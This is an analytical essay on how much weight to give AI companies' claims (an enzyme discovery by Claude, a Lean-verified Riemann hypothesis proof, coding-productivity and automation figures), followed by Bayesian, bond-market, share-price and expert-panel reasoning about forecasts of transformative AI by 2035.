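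Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a *New York Times* report, reports that he first found them in 2022 and was a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that included them. His group had not published its work, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper with Claude, and he feared that Anthropic had used the drafts to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

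Mestre's account makes it more likely that the enzyme system is real, because another group had found it independently of Anthropic. It also means that Claude was not the first to find it. It is harder to establish whether Claude found it unaided. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* reports that Claude's session records show it recognising the repeats directly in the DNA, and traces this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. This is some evidence that Claude was not just recalling Mestre's drafts, but it comes from Anthropic's own scientists.

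Anthropic could let outsiders read the full prompts and session records. It could also repeat the search on other families of enzymes and ask specialists how many of the findings they already knew. If most were new to them, it would matter much less whether Mestre's drafts had influenced this one.

Even if Mestre found everything first, Claude may have done in a day what Anthropic estimates would take an experienced scientist weeks or months, and that speed would be useful to a drug company.

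### Proofs that a computer can check

OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so the 722 manuscripts can't all be counted as established theorems.

Even with a Lean proof, someone has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. If the statement accidentally includes an extra assumption, Lean may correctly accept a proof of something much easier. Checking hundreds of new statements for this kind of mistake takes a lot of expert time.

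A famous problem is easier to check in this respect because experts already agree on how to state it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had good reason to be wary because people announce such proofs every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had also published only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper.

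The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people successfully compiled Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separate programs checked the proof itself. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that its main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

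On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved. That doesn't show that the institute doubted the proof, because its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to study.

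Lean can confirm the theorem but not how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He is an expert who saw the work firsthand, but he is also an Anthropic employee. OpenAI's claim to have solved another old problem led to a related dispute over credit, because a leading mathematician said he had been using the company's AI to work towards a solution. To learn what Claude can do without a mathematician like Alpöge, outsiders would have to give it other open problems and record how much help it needed.

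### More code, but not much more software

Programmers can produce much more with AI without their customers noticing much difference. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise in proportion.

A 180% increase means 2.8 times as much activity, and a 30% increase means 1.3 times as many releases. At the top of the range, programmers would therefore be doing more than twice as much coding for each release. Some of the extra work may improve the software, but some may be unnecessary. Programmers also still have to decide what to build and check that it works, and AI may not speed up those tasks as much.

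Citing only the 180% would greatly exaggerate AI's effect on the software people use. But a real improvement in the tools might not show up in downloads, since users have limited time and may not want more software. Downloads are also a poor measure of programs that a company writes for its own staff.

A company that sells coding tools will naturally advertise how much coding the tools do. Its customers should ask whether they finished projects sooner, fixed more bugs or spent less for the same result.

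### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic also reported in September that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings behind these figures.

The figure is precise, but outsiders can't reproduce it without access to Anthropic's work. A generous rater could also inflate it. If Claude led 18% of the work, and the rater credited it with all of that plus a tenth of the rest, the index would show 26%.

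The same bias would also have inflated the February figure. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work then, the index would have been about 10%, but it was below 1%. A constant bias therefore can't explain most of the rise. The bias would have had to grow, which could have happened if Anthropic changed the rating model or if more of the work became hard to classify.

Leading 26% of the research is also different from speeding it up by 26%. If Claude did its share instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at about 1.9 times. If both figures are roughly right, Claude must also be speeding up work that people lead, or doing research that nobody would otherwise have done. METR's estimate and Anthropic's disclosure to investors that it had met its acceleration threshold make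 a large change more credible, but neither confirms the 26% figure.

Anthropic could ask METR to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings, then publish how often the two sets of ratings matched. That would cost little compared with the research itself.

### The cost of believing too much or too little

Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after Anthropic's enzyme announcement. Investors who sold because they expected Claude's enzyme to compete with existing tools were relying on a headline. The preprint, available the same day, reported that Anthropic had not yet shown the enzyme to be active.

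The opposite mistake is to dismiss a claim because the company gains from it. Alpöge found his proof just before Anthropic's stock market debut and asked Amodei whether he could announce it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A cynic would have found the timing suspicious. It was sensible to wait a day for the Lean community's checks, but it would have been wrong to reject the proof because Anthropic employed him.

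Some people have to act before better evidence arrives. Suppose a hospital's head of security thinks there is only a 20% chance that a new model is as good at hacking as its maker claims. If it is, she expects a 10% chance of an attack that would cost the hospital $5 million. Her expected loss is $100,000, so she should spend $50,000 on fixes that would prevent the attack, even though she thinks the company is probably exaggerating.

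## How far should company behaviour move a forecast of transformative AI?

Tests and proofs can show what a model does today, but not whether AI will transform the economy within ten years. Many people rely on company leaders for that forecast. They have to infer what the leaders believe from what the company does, and then infer from those beliefs what will happen.

### From belief to truth

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will transform the economy by 2035. She estimates a 90% chance that the leaders of frontier companies would believe this if it were true, because they would see it coming, and a 50% chance that they would believe it if it were false, because they are enthusiasts. If she became certain that they believed it, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and by Bayes' rule her forecast would rise from 20% to 31%.

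In practice she can't be certain that the companies' leaders believe a transformation is coming. Suppose everything the companies have said, signed and given up makes her 85% confident that they do. Her forecast is 31% if they believe it and about 5% if they don't, because people so close to the technology would probably notice a transformation coming. Her overall forecast is therefore 0.85 × 31% + 0.15 × 5%, or about 27%.

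Her starting assumptions already implied a 58% chance that the leaders believed it. All the evidence of sincerity together raised that to 85%, but moved her forecast by only seven points. A single piece of evidence moves it much less. If OpenAI's advertising has a likelihood ratio of 0.75, it lowers her confidence in the leaders' sincerity from 85% to 81%, and her forecast from 27% to 26%.

The result depends heavily on the 0.5.

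| Chance that leaders would believe it even if it were false | Forecast if they are certainly sincere | Forecast if she is 85% confident they are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 59% |

In the middle row, removing her last doubts about the leaders' sincerity would add four points to her forecast, while lowering the 0.5 to 0.3 would add ten. She would therefore learn more by asking how easily the leaders could be sincere but wrong.

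### How easily could the leaders be wrong?

Company leaders see models before anyone else does, and they see internal measurements that they don't publish. OpenAI had not released the model that wrote its 722 mathematical manuscripts, and Anthropic removed forecasts for its future models from METR's public report. Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?* reports that the investor Cathie Wood counts the models Anthropic keeps to itself as a commercial advantage. If private information like this tends to correct false beliefs, 0.5 is too high.

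But the leaders' head start is probably a matter of months, and the forecast runs to 2035. The leaders also know no more about hospitals, courts and factories than the people who run those places. A figure of 0.3 might suit the claim that AI will soon do most of a company's own programming, while 0.7 might suit a claim about the whole economy.

People who expect AGI are more likely to found or join an AI company, which raises the share of believers inside these companies. Suppose that in 2015, 1,000 people had the skills to do so, and 50 of them expected AGI within 20 years. If half of those 50 joined an AI company, and one in 100 of the others did, about 70% of the people in the companies would be believers, compared with 5% of the original group. This would be true whether or not AGI was coming.

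Altman's 2015 blog post and Amodei's early work on AI risk are good evidence that both men are sincere. But they also show that both took powerful AI seriously before ChatGPT or Claude existed, so their belief is weaker evidence about what they have seen since. An insider's change of mind is more informative. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported in early 2026 that a senior employee at an AI company had come to expect AGI later than before. He had hoped that training models to reason about mathematics and code would also make them good at messier tasks, such as organising an event, but it mostly hadn't.

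Two well-known sceptics, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, used to think that AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it was coming at all. By 2025, according to the policy researcher Helen Toner, they thought it was about ten years off. Neither started out believing in short timelines, so selection can't easily explain the change.

Money can also distort sincere beliefs. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, or more than $20 billion each on average, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). People with that much at stake can mislead themselves without lying, by checking the arguments against their view more carefully than the arguments for it. Costly actions don't rule this out, because people also risk a lot on wishful thinking.

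Five chief executives should count as fewer than five independent witnesses, because they read the same research, hire one another's staff and watch the same trends. If they had formed their beliefs independently, five ratios of 1.8 would raise the outsider's forecast from 20% to 83%. In early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, Altman said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Amodei expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two to three years. If the same results had persuaded all three, they were closer to one witness than to three. Counting the five executives as two independent witnesses would give a forecast of 45%.

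Outside forecasters react to the same news. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, then back to October 2032 by July 2026. 80,000 Hours thinks opinion changes more than the technology does.

Investment can also reveal what companies expect. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. From these figures, Wachter and Wachter calculate in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that a boom large enough to match this investment would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. That figure estimates what the firms must expect if they are investing sensibly. It is a good forecast of the economy only if the firms are right, and they too may share sources and have motives for optimism.

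### An expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and other experts, as well as superforecasters and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

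Journalists can easily drop the condition and report that experts expect AGI by 2050. Multiplying each probability by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On these figures, the chance of AGI doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s.

The panel's definition of AGI is also demanding. The system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times their cost. An AI that outperformed nearly every lawyer and programmer but only 80% of psychotherapists would not meet the definition.

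The economy could therefore change a great deal before the panel agreed that AGI existed. In the same survey, experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least on the scale of agriculture's, and another 35% chance that it would be on the scale of electricity's. If the industrial revolution falls between the two, their answers imply a 35% to 70% chance of transformative AI by 2040, well above the chance they gave for AGI by about the same date.

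An outsider who adopts the panel's figures shouldn't then raise them because Altman and Amodei seem sincere. The panellists have heard both men too, and some of them work in the industry, so she would be counting the same evidence twice.

The panel also has weaknesses. AI experts also chose their field, although the superforecasters, who mostly did not, gave very similar answers. On the AGI question, panellists forecast what the panel will come to agree on, which may differ from what is true. According to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct an error in an earlier report about this kind of question. The experts may also underestimate the pace of progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview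 before the survey closed.

Some independent forecasters expect much faster progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to promise silence about OpenAI even though he expected to lose his equity, now forecasts AI with the AI Futures Project. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's record makes a commercial motive unlikely, but he chose to work at OpenAI, so selection applies to him as well. His milestone also covers only programming, which may change years before the rest of the economy.

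### Interest rates

Most people who buy government bonds don't sell AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise if people expected transformative AI, whether they expected it to go well or badly. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer or dead in 20 years. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

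A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, shows the size of the effect. With a term added for the risk of death, it is:

real interest rate = impatience + annual risk of death + γ × growth in consumption

Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1, the risk of death is negligible and consumption grows by 2% a year, the rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues take economic growth of 30% a year as their threshold for transformative AI. If consumption grew that fast, the rate would be 31%.

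Chow and colleagues argue that real interest rates rise when people expect faster growth. In data from inflation-linked bonds in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, they found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. In an earlier forum post, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

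Low interest rates are good evidence against near-certainty but poor evidence against a moderate probability. Suppose a bond that pays out in 30 years yields 2% after inflation, and investors then decide there is a 20% chance that the money will be worthless to them, because they will be dead or already have everything they want. They would pay 20% less for the bond, which raises its yield to about 2.8%. A 50% chance would raise it to 4.4%, and a 90% chance to about 10%. A rise of 0.8 points would be hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves interest rates.

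"Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that many estimates of the natural real rate in the US, the rate after temporary shocks have passed, have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020. AI news doesn't seem to be the reason, because the paper's four estimates fell by totals of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over the three-day periods around major model releases.

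In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi found a change in the same direction. They examined US government bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was clear only around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. It was statistically significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release, but over 30 days the pooled result was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

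If good news about AI lowers rates, the simple theory has the sign wrong or investors expect something other than fast growth. Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that each release cut expected annual growth in consumption by about 0.05 points, or almost 1.5 points over all 30. That would be most of a normal growth rate of about 2%. They find the figure surprisingly large themselves and discuss other explanations:

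- AI might enrich shareholders while the people whose savings determine bond prices grow poorer.
- It might enrich people who save most of what they gain, so that more money chases safe bonds.
- It might make government debt safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, because tax revenue would rise much faster than spending.

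Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US default moved little, which counts somewhat against the last explanation. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. This fits the first explanation, because anyone can download open models, so their benefits may spread more widely.

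Theorists also disagree about whether expecting transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca calculated that if wealth determined who controlled AI's labour, competition for wealth beforehand would push one-year rates to between 10% and 16%. A year later he published a model in which AI could raise growth and lower the safe interest rate. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth people expect. For instance, people who expect more of the same goods have less reason to save, but people who expect a treatment for ageing might save everything they can to buy it.

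Bond prices therefore suggest that investors pay attention to AI, but don't indicate what investors think it will do. The outsider should lower her forecast only slightly in response. If today's interest rates are 0.85 times as likely when a transformation is coming as when it isn't, her forecast falls from 27% to 24%.

### Anthropic's share price

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price of $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal. That figure is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares the company may still have to issue. The "$2 trillion" in some headlines matches the first day's opening price of $111.50. The shares closed that day at $97.17.

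The $83 price requires extraordinary commercial success, but not AGI. For buyers at that price to earn 10% a year for five years, Anthropic would have to be worth $2.4 trillion in late 2031. If investors then pay 25 times annual profit, and a quarter of revenue is profit, the company would need revenue of about $390 billion a year. That is 5.7 times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or growth of 42% a year, but still less than 1% of the $40 trillion value of knowledge work.

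Analysts' valuations differ mostly for ordinary business reasons. Needham expects revenue to grow by more than 150% in fiscal 2027 and operating margins to eventually exceed 35%. Aswath Damodaran of New York University valued the shares at about $76 because he expected higher data-centre costs and more pressure from regulators.

A transformation might not justify a much higher price. Even if AI did half of all knowledge work by 2035, competition might hold the industry's revenue to $2 trillion a year. If Anthropic took a third of that, with the same margin and the same multiple of profit, it would be worth $4.2 trillion in 2035. Buyers who want a 10% annual return would pay about $1.8 trillion for it now. The offer price is therefore consistent with either a transformation or ordinary commercial success.

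Share prices are also a poor guide to outcomes in which shareholders can't collect. If AI kills everyone, or a government seizes the company, the shareholders get nothing. An investor who sees a 30% chance of this should pay 30% less than one who ignores it, but she can't easily profit by betting against the shares. If everyone dies, nobody will pay her, and if the company thrives, she loses money. Chow and colleagues add that even a good outcome could raise or lower share prices, since higher interest rates would make distant profits worth less today.

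People may also buy the shares without believing the forecasts. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX told reporters that some of the demand might come from investors who did not want to miss out. A programmer who fears that AI will take her job might buy shares in Anthropic as insurance, and pay more for them than she expects to get back.

### How quickly capability spreads

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accepts that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but predicts that its effects will take decades. It distinguishes between inventing better models, turning them into useful products, and adopting those products. The last two stages move at the speed of people and institutions. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. Where mistakes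 are dangerous, as in medicine, the process is even slower, because a system that does well in tests can fail in use.

Their argument doesn't require the leaders to be insincere, or even wrong about the models. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by 80,000 Hours, similarly said that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict".

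Revenue is the best evidence against the view that AI is spreading more slowly than its enthusiasts think. If that view were right, enthusiasts should have overestimated revenue. Early in 2025 a group of forecasters, most of them bullish about AI, predicted its progress for that year. On average they were about right about test scores, but they underestimated revenue. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow two and a half times, to $16 billion a year, and it grew almost fivefold, to $30 billion. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic alone was earning more than twice that annual rate. Usage-based charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of that year, so most of the revenue came from customers using its products rather than from idle subscriptions.

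Adoption has been less impressive. McKinsey's survey found that more large companies were expanding their use of agents, but the share of companies reporting an effect on earnings had not risen. 80,000 Hours suggests that models may have only just become useful enough for ordinary workplaces, which would cause a burst of adoption even if the technology were improving at a steady rate.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning revenue at a rate of about $118 billion a year, or 0.3% of the value of knowledge work. If customers pay a tenth of what people would have charged for the same work, the two companies' models are doing about 3% of knowledge work by value. That is very fast growth for a technology that reached the public in late 2022. The models are not doing the other 97%, which includes most of the jobs that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to change slowly.

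Much depends on whether future AI will need workplaces to change around it, as electric motors did, or will fit into existing jobs like a new employee. Employees learn a job by doing it, and 80,000 Hours notes that in 2025 models still did this poorly. If companies solve that problem, the history of electricity will be a much worse guide.

The outsider can allow for slow diffusion by splitting her forecast into two steps. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that sufficiently capable AI will exist early enough and, if it does, a 40% chance that it will transform the economy by 2035. Her forecast of transformation by 2035 is then 20%. The leaders' beliefs are evidence mainly about the first step. If she raises that probability to 60% because of them, her forecast rises only to 24%.

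### Preparing without believing

The outsider gives AI a 27% chance of transforming the economy by 2035, so they think it probably won't. As with the hospital's spending on security, preparing can still be worthwhile if that probability is higher than the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent.

Suppose she advises a government on three measures. Each would prevent $25 billion of losses if the transformation came, and would be useless otherwise.

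| Measure | Cost | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Design and test a system for paying people who suddenly lose their jobs | $0.5 billion | 2% |
| Expand retraining colleges | $6 billion | 24% |
| Rebuild the tax system so that it depends less on wages | $20 billion | 80% |

The evidence about the companies matters only for the second measure, which is worth its cost if her forecast is 27% but not if it is 20%. She should recommend the first measure even if she learns that the company leaders are bluffing and her forecast drops to 5%, and she should reject the third even if she is certain that they are sincere.

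The government could also wait for more evidence before deciding about the colleges. 80,000 Hours expects that by about 2032 AI will be using so much of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff that its use of them can't keep growing at the current rate. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, progress will probably slow, and the government could lower its forecast. But colleges take years to build and staff, so waiting until 2032 would leave little time if the transformation came in 2035.
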